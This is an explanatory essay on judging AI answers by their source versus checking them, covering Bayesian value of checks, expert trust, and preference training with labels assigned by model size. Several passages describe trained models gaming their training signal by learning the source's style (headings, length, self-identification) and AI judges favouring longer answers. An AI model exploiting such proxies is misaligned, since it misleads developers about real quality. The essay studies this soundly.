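# Judging AI answers by who produced them instead of by whether they are right

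## What a source can tell you about an answer, and what a check adds

Source-based judgement means accepting or ranking an answer because of who or what produced or approved it, without checking it. A check is any procedure that tests an answer's content, such as running code, redoing a derivation or looking up a fact. AI developers need a huge number of judgements about which answers are good, to train and test their systems, and they cannot check everything. So many answers count as right because a larger model, an expert or a verified human produced or approved them.

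People judged answers by their source long before there were AI systems, and one well-documented case comes from mathematics. In 1992–93 Vladimir Voevodsky, who later won the Fields Medal, wrote a paper containing a lemma that his approach to motivic cohomology depended on. From 1993 several groups of mathematicians studied the paper in seminars and used it in their own work. None of them noticed that the proof of the lemma contained a mistake and that the lemma could not be saved as stated. Voevodsky found the error only in 1999–2000, while giving lectures at which a colleague, Pierre Deligne, took notes and checked every step. In the summer 2014 newsletter of the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, he gave a general reason why the error had lasted so long. He wrote that a technical argument by a trusted author, if it is hard to check and resembles arguments known to be correct, is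 "hardly ever checked in detail".

The readers were not obviously wrong to trust him. His name was good evidence, and checking would have taken each of them a great deal of work. The damage turned out to be small, because a weaker and more complicated lemma was enough for every application, but the readers had no way of knowing that in advance. At least in simple cases, we can work out fairly exactly how much evidence a name provides and when a check is worth the effort.

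### Four settings

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of which answers are better. A rater reads a prompt and two answers and picks one. This gives a preference pair: two answers to one prompt, one marked "chosen" and the other "rejected". In the classic recipe, developers fit a second model, the reward model, to many such pairs. It assigns each answer a number r, and the probability that a rater prefers A to B is modelled on the difference:

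P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

The developers then adjust the language model until its answers score high, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started. Direct preference optimization (DPO) does without the reward model. It raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, measuring both against a frozen copy of the starting model. For a chosen answer w and a rejected answer l, training minimises

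−log σ( β [ log π(w)/π₀(w) − log π(l)/π₀(l) ] ),

where π is the model in training, π₀ the frozen copy, and β a constant that sets how tightly the method holds the model to its starting point. Neither formula has a term for why an answer got the mark "chosen". A careful rater, a hurried rater and a script that always marks the larger model's answer all produce data of the same form.

In debate, two AI models argue for competing answers before a judge (a person or another model) who knows less than they do. Debate is meant to help a judge who could never have found the answer see which side's case withstands the other's objections. In a looser variant, several models answer the same question, read one another's answers and revise their own.

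In AI-assisted review, someone has to decide whether a piece of work, such as a manuscript or a change to a program, is good enough, and a model supplies comments or writes the whole review. The work usually comes with names and with information about whether a person or an AI system wrote it.

An AI judge is a language model that scores or compares answers in place of a person. It often compares them with a reference answer, which a benchmark or grader treats as correct. Someone wrote or approved that reference answer too, and strong models sometimes disagree with the expert who did.

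In any of these settings, the evaluator may see a source label, which is a true or false statement of who produced the answer. Experimenters can measure how much the label matters by removing all information about the source (blind evaluation) or by attaching a deliberately false label (a swapped label).

### The source as evidence

Bayes' rule puts a source and a check on the same scale. Its odds form, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* includes among the principal rules of inference, suits the comparison of two answers, because evidence supports one hypothesis by undermining its rivals:

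posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio.

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if A is better, divided by its probability if B is better.

Suppose a larger model wrote answer A, and the larger model gives the better answer in 70% of such comparisons. The prior odds for A are then 0.7 to 0.3, or 7/3. Now suppose a check points to B. If the check is right 80% of the time, it points to B in 20% of the cases where A is better and in 80% of the cases where B is better, so the likelihood ratio is 1/4. The posterior odds are 7/3 × 1/4 = 7/12, which makes the probability of A about 0.37, and the evaluator should switch to B. If the check is right only 60% of the time, the likelihood ratio is 0.4/0.6 = 2/3, the posterior odds are 14/9, and the probability of A is about 0.61. The evaluator should then pick A whichever answer the check points to.

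The crossover comes at 70%. A check overturns the source only if it is more accurate than the source. This assumes that the check errs equally often in both directions and that the check and the source are conditionally independent, meaning that once you know the truth, knowing one doesn't help you predict the other. If the check tends to go wrong on the same answers as the source, the multiplication is not valid.

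A check that cannot change the decision is worth nothing. *The Value of Information and Control*, a section of David Poole and Alan Mackworth's textbook on artificial intelligence, defines the value of a piece of information as the expected value of the best policy that can use it, minus the expected value of the best policy that cannot. This value is never negative, since the agent can always ignore the information, and it is zero if the best decision stays the same whatever the information turns out to be. It is also the most the agent should pay for the information. In one of the book's examples, hearing a fire alarm directly is worth 16.3 units, and a relay that makes this possible costs 20, so it is not worth installing.

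Let L be the loss from picking the worse answer. Without a check, the evaluator picks A and errs 30% of the time, for an expected loss of 0.3L. With the 80% check, the best policy is to follow the check, which errs 20% of the time, for an expected loss of 0.2L. The check reduces the expected loss by 0.1L, so it is worth running only if the resources it uses are worth less than that. The same calculation for other accuracies gives the following.

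| Accuracy of the check | Probability of A after the check points to B | Best choice | Value of the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.61 | A | 0 |
| 70% | 0.50 | either | 0 |
| 80% | 0.37 | B | 0.1L |
| 95% | 0.11 | B | 0.25L |

Even a perfect check is worth only 0.3L, because the source was already right 70% of the time.

Weak checks can add up, though. Three independent checks of 60% accuracy that all point to B multiply the odds by 8/27 and bring A down to about 0.41, so together they outweigh the source. The three checks together are worth only 0.02L, but any one of them alone would be worth nothing. The calculation also treats the choice as a one-off. A developer who checks a larger model's answer also learns something about the model, which helps in later comparisons.

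A strong enough check can make an answer credible even if its source has no standing. In April 2013 Yitang Zhang, an adjunct professor at the University of New Hampshire, sent the *Annals of Mathematics* a proof that infinitely many pairs of primes lie within 70 million of each other. "Nobody knew him," the mathematician Peter Sarnak said in an Institute for Advanced Study newsletter. Referees went through the paper, and the journal accepted it in three weeks. As an invented example, suppose an editor gives an unknown author's sensational proof a one in a hundred chance of being correct, and refereeing passes every correct proof and one wrong proof in a thousand. If the proof passes, the odds that it is correct rise from 1 to 99 to about 10 to 1, which raises the probability from 0.01 to about 0.91.

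### When the argument makes the author irrelevant

In these examples the source and the check both count, and the evaluator multiplies them. In one important case, though, the source should count for little or nothing. Eliezer Yudkowsky's post *Argument Screens Off Authority* (2007) illustrates it with Barry, a famous geologist, and Charles, a fourteen-year-old delinquent. Each makes a counterintuitive claim about rocks without supporting it, and a listener, Arthur, reasonably gives Barry's claim a 90% probability and Charles's 10%. Both then present full technical cases that are equally good, with references that hold up. If Arthur can follow the arguments, Barry keeps at best a minor advantage.

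Yudkowsky explains the asymmetry with a garden sprinkler. It runs during 10% of the night, and while it runs the sidewalk is slippery with probability 90%. Knowing only that it is night, one should give "slippery" 9%. Knowing that the sprinkler is on, one should give it 90%, and learning in addition that it is night changes nothing, because night bears on the sidewalk only by way of the sprinkler. In the jargon of causal graphs, the sprinkler "screens off" the night. Expertise works the same way. A true claim tends to have good arguments behind it, experts come across those arguments, and the arguments move their opinions. An expert's belief is therefore evidence that good arguments exist. Someone who has the arguments in hand no longer needs that evidence:

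P(truth | argument, expert) = P(truth | argument).

Multiplying in the expert's reputation as well would count the same evidence twice.

The equation holds only for someone who can follow the argument. To anyone else, as Yudkowsky grants, technical arguments are "just impressive noises", and how much to believe them depends a great deal on who is making them. Authority still matters somewhat to a competent listener, because a good authority is more likely to know of counterevidence that the argument leaves out, and judging a single step may take intuitions that come only with decades of experience.

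An early commenter on *Argument Screens Off Authority* objected that these conditions rarely hold, because few audiences get a full technical case they are able to understand, and the arguments people present are often a small fraction of what convinced them. Yudkowsky conceded the point but replied that people still rely too much on authority where they can partly evaluate the arguments. A much later commenter thought the opposite error was now more common, because audiences overrate their own understanding, and a partial reading may well miss a single flaw that invalidates the argument. Both may be right about different audiences. If a half-followed argument is a check of perhaps 60% accuracy, the odds calculation suggests that it should not override a source that is right 70% of the time.

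Voevodsky's lemma adds a complication, because his readers had the full argument in print and were about as competent as readers get, but they had not gone through it line by line. Once readers have followed an argument, knowing who wrote it tells them nothing more about whether it is right, but merely having access to the argument doesn't have this effect.

### What a novice can go on

Someone who cannot follow an argument can still have evidence about whom to believe. The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, considered a hard case in which two putative experts contradict each other and a novice has no prospect of becoming an expert in time to decide between them. He listed five kinds of evidence the novice might use: the arguments the two put forward, agreement from other experts, appraisals by third parties (including credentials), the experts' interests and biases, and their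 track records.

Arguments can help a little even when the novice cannot evaluate them. If one expert answers every point the other makes, and the other never manages a rebuttal, the novice may take this as a sign of superior expertise. Goldman calls this indirect justification, since the novice first infers from the performance that the expert knows more, and only then accepts the expert's conclusion. He also warns that quick and smooth replies are a poor indicator, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can produce them without the knowledge. This warning is especially relevant to AI debate, because language models are fluent on nearly every subject, including those they get wrong, so a judge can learn almost nothing from how smoothly they argue.

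Agreement is the most tempting evidence and the easiest to overrate. Goldman shows why with Bayes' rule. Let X and Y be two people who both believe a hypothesis H. The likelihood ratio for their joint belief splits into two factors:

If X and Y both believe H, the likelihood ratio for H given their beliefs is the product of two ratios: [P(X believes H | H) / P(X believes H | not H)] × [P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H) / P(Y believes H | X believes H, and not H)]. The first ratio is how many times as likely X is to believe H when H is true as when it is false. The second is the same ratio for Y, given that X believes H.

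If Y is a disciple who believes whatever X believes, the second factor is 1/1 and Y adds nothing. The factor is also 1 if Y goes along with X 80% of the time whether H is true or false. Goldman calls such a person a non-discriminating reflector. Y adds evidence only if Y is more likely to agree with X when X is right than when X is wrong, so the two must be at least partly conditionally independent. Suppose an answer has a 0.70 probability of being right after one approver, who is right 70% of the time, accepts it. A second approver with the same record who reached the verdict independently raises that probability to 0.84, while any number of reflectors leave it at 0.70.

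The seminars that worked through Voevodsky's paper seem to be an example of this. Several groups accepted the lemma, but if none would have rejected a false one, their agreement added almost no evidence beyond the author's own word. A panel of AI judges trained on similar text may have the same problem.

Goldman cites a study of published reports on new cancer drugs to illustrate how interests can bias research. Research sponsored by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions 38% of the time, compared with 5% for research sponsored by drug companies. A novice can often find out who funded research, while most facts about an expert are harder to find out. A bias that runs through a whole field is also much harder to see from outside.

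Goldman thinks track records may be the novice's best evidence. Even in a field he does not understand, a novice can score some answers, because a claim he cannot check now may become one he can check later. Few people today could work out whether Santa Fe will see a solar eclipse on April 22, 2130, but on that day anyone in the street there will be able to tell. Likewise, a car owner who cannot repair an engine can see whether it runs after the repair. Someone who keeps getting such things right, when many answers were possible, evidently knows something. Once the novice has verified a few experts this way, he can extend some trust to the people they train and vouch for.

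*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* rejects this programme. It agrees that novices have little hope of settling the disputed issue themselves, because the experts are better trained, but argues for giving up the problem altogether. A developer can sometimes follow a version of that advice by leaving a disputed preference pair out of the training data, but someone who must accept or refuse a piece of code can't avoid the decision.

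### When reliance is justified

Let s be the probability that the source is right about this answer, c the accuracy of the available check, k the cost of the check, and L the loss from a wrong answer. Skipping the check is the right policy if c is no greater than s, or if k is greater than (c − s)L. Going by the source therefore requires that you know s, that s stays stable, and that one of these inequalities holds.

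To know s, the evaluator needs a measured track record on the same kind of question. A title is a poor substitute. In *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, Mizrahi argues from empirical studies that experts' judgements under uncertainty are not significantly more likely to be true than novices'. That cannot be so for mechanics and astronomers, whose successes anyone can see, but the argument is a good reason to measure. The record must also come from the right domain, since a larger model's record on general chat is little evidence of how well it answers questions about tax law. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) reviews psychological research which found that preschoolers keep track of who has labelled familiar objects correctly, and that children don't expect a specialist's knowledge to extend beyond the specialty.

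The source's errors must also be unrelated to whatever the answers were selected for. Suppose a source gets 90 of 100 answers right, and someone keeps only the 20 that most impress readers. These include 8 of the 10 wrong answers, because some kinds of wrong answer are impressive. The source's record is still 90%, but only 60% of the remaining answers are right. Bayes' rule gives the same figure. The original odds of 9 to 1 are multiplied by the ratio of the selection rates (12/90 for right answers, 8/10 for wrong ones) and fall to 1.5 to 1. RLHF makes this condition hard to meet because it repeatedly selects for answers that raters approve of, so any errors that win approval accumulate.

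The source must also have no incentive to exploit the trust. A good record built under inspection may not last once the inspections stop. Voevodsky described a mild form of this, in which nobody sets out to deceive, in Nautilus' *In Mathematics, Mistakes Aren't What They Used to Be*. A mathematician who fears that a competitor will publish first is tempted to skip details. The next author takes this as normal and gives even fewer, and students learn that this is how things are done. The incentive alone lowers s, and s falls faster when readers check less.

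If an answer can be checked easily and accurately, there is no excuse for judging it by its source instead, however good the source's record.

Complete deference, where the evaluator adopts the source's probability as her own, takes far more to justify. *Purely Bayesian counterfactuals versus Newcomb's paradox* (2020) proves that it is correct if the source is an honest Bayesian reasoner who has the same prior beliefs as the evaluator and all of her data, possibly with more besides. Suppose the source assigns probability p to a claim. The evaluator knows only that the source has one of the bodies of data that would lead it to p, so she should assign the average of the probabilities they support, which is p because each of them supports p. But if she has run a check of her own, she has evidence that the source may lack, and the proof no longer shows that she should defer.

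### Two extremes

A computer-checked proof is at one end of the range. A mathematician writes the argument in a formal language, and a program called a proof assistant verifies that each step follows by the rules. A stranger's proof that passes is as good as a Fields medallist's. Voevodsky turned to proof assistants after finding the mistake in his lemma, and a further mistake strengthened his case for using them. In 1998 Carlos Simpson had published an argument that a theorem Voevodsky and Mikhail Kapranov had published around 1990 could not be true. Simpson could not identify the faulty step, and Voevodsky and Kapranov had strong reputations. Other researchers stopped using the result, but no one pushed to settle the question. Voevodsky believed he was right until the autumn of 2013, when, as he told Nautilus, he established that the main theorem was "plainly wrong". He and Kapranov had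 proved the difficult cases and never bothered to check the simple one. For fifteen years, experts had faced the same problem a novice does when two credible sources contradict each other. A proof assistant would have rejected the proof because of the missing case.

A proof assistant removes the need to trust a proof's author, but people must still trust that the program is sound. They must also check that the formal statement expresses the theorem they care about, because the program can certify a flawless proof of the wrong statement. Voevodsky's account of what a foundation for mathematics needs separates the formal rules, which a program can apply, from the structures that give the formulas meaning and let people encode their ideas in them.

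At the other end are judgements such as which of two research proposals is more promising. There is no procedure for checking the answer, and reviewers may disagree about what would count as success. If an outcome does arrive, it comes years later and only for the funded proposal, so the record we need to decide whose judgement to trust builds up slowly and lacks half the cases. The evaluator has to rely on credentials and agreement, which are weak evidence when everyone in a field has read the same papers and learned from the same few people. Checks here may well be no better than the 60% check in the example. In that case the source determines the verdict, even though nobody has measured its s.

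## Training data that marks the larger model's answer as the better one

A developer who needs preference pairs but has nobody to judge the answers can label them by which model wrote them. The developer sends each prompt to a large model and a small one, marks the large model's answer "chosen" and the small model's "rejected", and trains on the result without anyone reading either answer. Some pairs will be mislabeled, because the small model sometimes gives the better answer. Even so, one model trained this way did as well as a model trained on pairs that a much stronger AI judge had scored.

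### How a pair trains a model

The experiments below all use DPO. In a common version that corrects for length, which Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, adopted, the loss for a chosen answer w and a rejected answer l is

−log σ( (β/|w|) · log [π(w)/π₀(w)] − (β/|l|) · log [π(l)/π₀(l)] ).

As before, π is the model in training and π₀ is its frozen copy, so each logarithm is positive if training has made that answer more likely. The formula now also divides by |w| and |l|, the lengths of the answers in tokens (words or pieces of words), which keeps a long answer from counting for more just because it is long. We call the whole difference the margin, m. We can read σ(m) as the model's probability that w is the better answer, and the loss is large when that probability is small.

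The training update weights each pair by 1 − σ(m). At the start, the model and its frozen copy are identical, so m is 0 and every pair has weight 1/2. Later, the weight is near 1 for a pair that the model strongly ranks against its label, and near 0 for a pair that it ranks in agreement with its label by a wide margin. The loss depends only on the difference between the two terms, so it can fall while both answers become less likely, as long as the rejected one's probability falls by a larger factor.

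### From GPT-4's answers to a 3B model's

Intel's orca_dpo_pairs, an early dataset of this kind, contains 12,859 pairs of answers. According to *Clean an existing preference dataset*, a tutorial from the data-labelling tool company Argilla, the dataset's makers assumed that the answer from OpenAI's GPT-4 or GPT-3.5 Turbo was always better. Argilla shuffled the answers in each pair so that their order could not reveal the original label, then had GPT-4 Turbo score both. GPT-4 Turbo preferred the answer labelled worse in about 2,000 pairs and scored about 4,000 as ties. It agreed with the label in the remaining 6,900 or so, about 77% of the pairs with a winner.

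Argilla then dropped tied pairs, pairs whose better answer scored below 8, and pairs whose questions overlapped with a well-known set of school mathematics problems. A model trained on the remaining 5,922 pairs was better than one trained on all 12,859. It's hard to say how much of the improvement came from correcting labels, since the filter also removed weak answers. The judge also belonged to the same family as the models whose answers the original labels marked as better, and may have been biased towards them.

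A more expensive recipe uses a model to score answers from the beginning. Tülu 3, which the Allen Institute for AI published in 2024, was the state of the art among open recipes for turning a raw language model into an assistant. Its developers collected answers to 271,000 prompts from a pool of strong models and had OpenAI's GPT-4o score them, which cost about $10,000. For each prompt, they labeled the highest-scoring answer "chosen" and a lower-scoring one "rejected".

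Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, tested how much of this was necessary. They kept the prompts and the starting model, which had 8 billion parameters (8B) and had already learned to follow instructions by imitating good answers, but removed the strong models and the judge. Qwen 2.5 3B, a small open model from Alibaba, wrote every chosen answer, and the smaller Qwen 2.5 1.5B wrote every rejected one. Generating the answers took about 6% of the computation used to generate Tülu 3's, and labelling them took none.

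On 11 standard benchmarks covering knowledge, mathematics, reasoning, coding and instruction following, the starting model averaged 57.2. Training on the Tülu 3 pairs raised its average to 63.0, and training on the pairs whose chosen answers came from a 3B model raised it to 63.4. The 3B model itself averaged only 57.5, so the trained model scored about six points higher than either model whose answers it had learned from.

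The lead of 0.4 comes almost entirely from one benchmark, AlpacaEval 2, on which an AI judge compares chat answers. The two recipes tie at 66.1 across the other ten. Even a tie is remarkable, because GPT-4o had rated Tülu 3's chosen answers 4.44 out of 5 and the 3B model's 3.98.

### Learning from the difference

Geng and colleagues explain the result with their delta learning hypothesis, which is that a model can improve by learning the difference between a weak answer and a weaker one, even if imitating the better of the two would make it worse. For example, if the weak answer shows its working and the weaker one doesn't, the model can learn to show its working more fully than either answer does.

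The researchers tested preference training in a case where no chosen answer could be better than what the model being trained already produced. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and a weaker 3B model from the same family answered the same 50,000 prompts. Training the 8B model to prefer its own answers to the 3B model's raised its average on eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 64.3, with gains on seven of them. Training it to imitate its own answers lowered the average to 62.7. When the researchers reversed the labels and trained it to prefer the 3B model's answers, the average fell to 63.2. The gain is small, but the reversal rules out the explanation that any preference training on this material would have helped.

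Seven sizes of Qwen 2.5, from 0.5B to 72B, give 21 pairings of a larger model with a smaller one, and Geng and colleagues trained a student model on each. Results improved as the average quality gap between the two models' answers grew to about 0.55 points on GPT-4o's five-point scale, then levelled off. Two pairings, 72B over 32B and 72B over 14B, made the student worse than it was before training. In both, the larger model's answers were better on average, so the labels were no worse in principle, but the probabilities of both the chosen and the rejected answers fell during training. The researchers suspect that when both answers are much better than anything the student would write, pushing down the rejected one teaches the student to avoid good behaviour.

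The pairs that matched Tülu 3 were also somewhat noisy, with GPT-4o agreeing with the size label 80.5% of the time. A student trained on GPT-4o's labels for the same answers averaged 62.9, against 63.4 with the size labels, so changing about a fifth of the labels did not improve the average. However, the 80.5% measures agreement with GPT-4o, not accuracy. By an estimate that the researchers cite, GPT-4 agrees with human annotators only around 65% of the time.

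### Why wrong labels can do so little harm

Suppose a fraction q of the labels is right, and the wrong ones fall at random, with no connection to what the answers contain. At the first training step every pair pulls with the same weight, and swapping the labels of a pair exactly reverses its pull. If correctly labelled pairs would pull the model in direction g on average, the whole dataset pulls it by

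q·g − (1 − q)·g = (2q − 1)·g.

With q = 0.7, the pull is 0.4 times as strong as with perfect labels, but in the same direction. It is 0.61 times as strong with q = 0.805 and zero with q = 0.5.

A developer can partly make up for the weaker signal with more data. The random variation between pairs doesn't shrink with the signal, so matching the reliability of perfect labels takes about 1/(2q − 1)² times as many pairs, or roughly six times as many at q = 0.7. This may be worthwhile if labels from a judge cost money and labels from a size comparison are free.

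The formula holds only at the start of training. As the margin grows, the wrongly labelled pairs affect each update more and the correctly labelled ones affect it less. If every pair had the same margin, the two effects would balance once σ(m) reached q, so at q = 0.7 the model would stop at 70% confidence that the better answer is better. Random errors therefore slow training and limit how far it goes, but they don't reverse its direction.

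Geng and colleagues prove a related result for logistic regression, a simple method for sorting inputs into two classes. An input x is a list of d random numbers. A true rule θ*, also a list of d numbers, gives x the label 1 if its inner product with x is at least 0, and the label 0 otherwise. The student and two teachers use rules of the same form. A rule's accuracy depends only on its angle to θ*. The cosine of that angle is α₀ for the student, α_c for the better teacher and α_r for the worse one.

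The student trains to prefer the better teacher's label to the worse teacher's. An input on which the teachers agree has no effect, because the two pulls cancel. Averaged over all inputs, each step moves the student in the direction θ_c − θ_r, the better teacher's rule minus the worse one's, with both scaled to length 1. The component of this direction that points towards θ* is α_c − α_r. It is positive whenever one teacher is better than the other, however bad both are. Training can then improve the student if

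(α_c − α_r)(1 − α₀²) − α₀·N > 0.

N compares the teachers' errors with the student's. It is positive if the better teacher shares more of the student's mistakes than the worse teacher, because moving the student towards the better teacher then also reinforces those mistakes. If d is large and the teachers' errors point in random directions, N is nearly always close to zero, since two random directions in many dimensions are almost at right angles. For example, a student might be right 80% of the time and its teachers 70% and 60%. With more than 2,000 dimensions, at least 90% of such pairs of teachers can improve the student, provided training stops before the student also picks up the teachers' errors.

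The randomness matters here because language models learn from much of the same text, so a large model and the student may well share misconceptions that a small model is too weak to have acquired. N would then be positive, and the theorem does not guarantee that it is small.

The 2q − 1 calculation also assumes that the errors are random. Suppose the larger model gives the better answer 80% of the time on four-fifths of the prompts, but only 30% of the time on the remaining fifth, perhaps because it answers simple questions with long lectures. Overall, q is still 0.7. But the pull is +0.6 on the first group and −0.4 on the second, so training makes the student worse at simple questions even though the average pull is positive.

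Benchmark scores don't necessarily show whether the labels were right. In *Decomposing the Delta*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied models that write out their reasoning before answering. They trained an 8B student on pairs that marked a 7B model's reasoning as better than a 3B model's, without checking either. The student improved about as much as one trained on pairs from the much stronger DeepSeek-R1, in which a verifier had confirmed that the chosen answer was right and the rejected one wrong.

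In a second experiment, Lee and colleagues took both answers in each pair from the same model and varied which of them was correct. The student's mathematics score rose from about 71.1% before training to between 71.9% and 73.0% after it, depending on which answers were correct. Training the student to prefer a right answer to a wrong one raised the score most, but training it to prefer the wrong answer also raised it. This result differs from what Geng and colleagues found when they reversed their labels, and it means that an improved score is weak evidence that the labels are correct.

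### The model learns whatever separates the sources

In another experiment, Geng and colleagues defined a better answer as one with more bold headings. Llama 3.2 3B wrote 5.9 headings per answer before they trained it on answers with two or three.

| Training | Bold headings per answer afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| Imitate answers with 3 headings | 4.4 |
| Prefer 3 headings to 2 | 81.1 |
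| Prefer 2 headings to 3 | 1.1 |
| Prefer 3 headings to 3 | 6.1 |

After learning to prefer three headings to two, the model turned nearly every word into a heading. The experimenters had chosen headings as the goal, but the DPO loss does not depend on what anyone intended. If a larger model happens to use three headings where a smaller one uses two, training data that mark its answers as better also favor more headings, whether or not those answers are also more accurate.

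Labelling by size makes this worse, because the label only records which model wrote each answer. If q is 0.7, a student that learned to recognise better answers would fit 70% of the pairs. One that learned to recognise the larger model's style would fit all of them, including the 30% whose labels look like random errors when judged by quality.

Curci and colleagues worked out how strong this effect is. Suppose the larger model shows some feature, such as bold text, in a fraction p₁ of its answers, and the smaller model shows it in a fraction p₂. If the two models write independently and the feature is all you can see, the best guess at which answer has the label "chosen" is right with probability

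1/2 + |p₁ − p₂|/2.

If the larger model uses bold text in 80% of its answers and the smaller model in 30%, picking the answer with bold text, and guessing when both or neither have it, matches the label 75% of the time. That makes bold text a better guide to the label than quality at q = 0.7. More data won't help, because the same two models write every pair. If a different model had written the better answer each time, the habits of individual models would largely cancel out.

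In real pairs, it is easy to find differences in length or formatting between the larger model's answers and the smaller model's. In the judge-ranked data that Curci and colleagues used for comparison, the chosen answer was longer 55% of the time. It was longer 82% of the time when Qwen3 4B wrote the chosen answers and Qwen3 0.6B the rejected ones, and 87% of the time when Google's Gemma 2 27B was paired with Gemma 2 9B in the same way. Pairs of OLMo 2 models, from the Allen Institute, had almost no length bias, so the researchers looked at formatting. On school mathematics problems, they gave a simple classifier eleven features, such as bold text, bullet points and the way an answer marks its final result. Its score for ranking chosen answers above rejected ones was 83% for one pair of models and 100% for another, compared with 50% for guessing.

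They then trained several models on the same prompts with different answers. The table gives the average change over seven benchmarks, in percentage points.

| Model trained | Many models' answers, ranked by an AI judge | One larger and one smaller model (average of five pairs) | Nine models, ranked by benchmark scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 1.5B | +3.18 | +0.55 | +1.45 |
| Gemma 2 2B | +3.83 | +0.82 | +2.00 |
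| Qwen1.5 4B | +2.64 | +0.15 | +0.54 |
| Mistral 7B | +0.52 | +0.14 | +0.06 |

In the last column, every label still depends only on which model wrote the answer. The researchers sorted nine models into three tiers by their scores on tests of mathematics, coding and instruction following, and always preferred the answer from the higher tier. Ranking by size would not have worked across model families, since Gemma 2 2B outperforms the larger Qwen1.5 4B. Mixing answers from different models helped three of the four students, but most of the gap between this data and the judged data remained.

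Models trained on a single pair of sources became much better during training at telling chosen answers from rejected ones, without a matching improvement on the benchmarks. Curci and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the models had learned to recognize the source. They did not test this directly by removing the stylistic differences and training again.

It isn't clear why Curci and colleagues found single pairs so much worse than judged data when Geng and colleagues had found them equal. One reason may be that most of Curci and colleagues' students were finished chat models, while Geng and colleagues' were not. But an OLMo 2 1B model at the same early stage of training as Geng and colleagues' students also did badly, losing 0.14 points on average with single pairs and gaining 4.80 with the judged data. The choice of pairing may also matter. Curci and colleagues never tried Qwen 2.5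 3B over 1.5B, the pairing that had matched Tülu 3, and Llama 3B over 1B reached only 61.1 in the original experiments. A developer can't assume that a pairing that worked for one student will work for another.

### Size labels in current open models

By the end of 2025 the method had moved from experiments into the training of leading open models. *Olmo 3* (2025), the Allen Institute's report on its next family of models, describes 200,000 prompts for which Qwen3 32B wrote the chosen answer and Qwen3 0.6B the rejected one, each with its reasoning. The developers used this method partly because few open models showed their reasoning, so they could not assemble a varied pool of answers for a judge to rank. Their own model had also become good enough that imitating the 32B model's answers made it worse, but training it to prefer those answers to the 0.6B model's improved it on most tests. For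 the 32B version of Olmo 3, the score on the 2025 AIME mathematics competition rose from 66.2 to 70.7 and the score on a coding benchmark from 75.8 to 81.9. Scores on two tests of following precise instructions fell, from 83.9 to 80.6 and from 37.0 to 34.4.

For the version that answers without visible reasoning, the developers combined size-labelled pairs with pairs that a GPT model had judged, and found that both helped. In their first attempt at the judged pairs, they replaced GPT-4o with the newer GPT-4.1 and updated the pool of models, but the results were no better than with the previous generation's data, and in some cases worse. They suspected that nearly all the answers were now good, which left too little contrast. So even with a judge in place, they used what they knew about the sources, making sure that weak models always contributed answers and taking the worst answer as the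 rejected one.

Here, too, the trained models picked up habits from the models that produced their data. Larger models write longer answers and AI judges tend to favor them, so models trained on either kind of pair became wordy. In the chat data, the *Olmo 3* developers kept only pairs whose answers differed in length by at most 100 tokens. In *Research in the Wild*, a talk about bringing delta learning into Olmo 3, Geng and Lambert (2026) report that models also introduced themselves as ChatGPT, DeepSeek or Qwen. The developers filtered the chosen answers for such mentions but not the rejected ones, reasoning that a mistake in a rejected answer may be useful.

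The practice has spread beyond the Allen Institute. Hugging Face's *SmolLM3* (2025) introduced a 3B open model whose developers, according to Geng and Lambert, had arrived at a similar setup. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes training a model on Olmo 3's pairs of answers from a 32B and a 0.6B model. This lowered the model's accuracy at first, though the labels were probably not the cause. The model sends each token to a few of its many sub-networks, and a mechanism for spreading the work evenly among them was changing those assignments during DPO. After the developers switched the mechanism off, training improved the quality of the answers and preserved the model's reasoning.

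### An assumed order that turned out to be backwards

All of this depends on the larger model being better, which is usually a safe assumption for a 32B model and a 0.6B model from the same family. Developers also label answers by how they were made when they have much weaker grounds for doing so. In *CantoneseLLM v2*, Cheng, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had no human preference labels for their models that reason in Cantonese. For each prompt, they had their own model write two answers with an instruction to be extremely detailed and comprehensive, and two with a plain instruction. They labelled the first pair "positive" and the second "negative" because they expected that asking for thoroughness would produce better answers.

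The developers then had Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash score the answers. For the 8B model, the plain answer won on 54.2% of prompts and the detailed one on 19.9%, with ties on the rest. The larger model's plain answers also scored higher on average. Excluding ties, the assumed label was right about 27% of the time, so 2q − 1 is about −0.46. Training on those labels would have pushed the model in the wrong direction, and more data would only have made it do so more reliably. Scoring a few hundred answers would have been enough to show this.

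Cheng and colleagues chose their pairs by the measured scores instead, but also required the chosen answer to have a longer final response than the rejected one. The resulting data restored reasoning that the 8B model had lost in an earlier stage of training. It also taught the larger model to add text on multiple-choice tests that asked for only the letter of the answer. The share of its replies that were just a letter fell from 99% before supervised training to 70% after it, then to 10% after preference training. On a test of Hong Kong law, the model's score fell from 89.29 to 77.38 because 29 of its 84 replies no longer began with a letter that the grading program could read.

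## Rewarding a model for answers that look like an expert's

Adversarial imitation judges every answer the model writes during training, unlike training on pairs labelled by size, which never judges the model's own answers. A second model, the critic, learns to tell an expert's answers from those of the model in training, and training rewards the model for answers that the critic mistakes for the expert's. The developer needs questions with expert answers, which may come from people or a stronger AI system, but not a checker or ratings.

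### What the critic computes

In each round, the model writes several answers to each question in a batch, and the critic trains on a mixture of these answers and the expert's. For every answer, the critic outputs a probability D that the expert wrote it, and the model gets D as its reward for each of its own answers. Reinforcement learning then makes the answers that score above the average for their question more likely and the others less likely. Because this changes the model, the critic has to train again.

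For one question, let p_expert be the probability that an expert gives a certain answer, and p_model the probability that the model gives it. If the critic sees as many expert answers as model answers, its training pushes it towards the D that maximises

p_expert · log D + p_model · log(1 − D).

The derivative is zero when p_expert/D = p_model/(1 − D), which gives the optimal critic:

D = p_expert / (p_expert + p_model).

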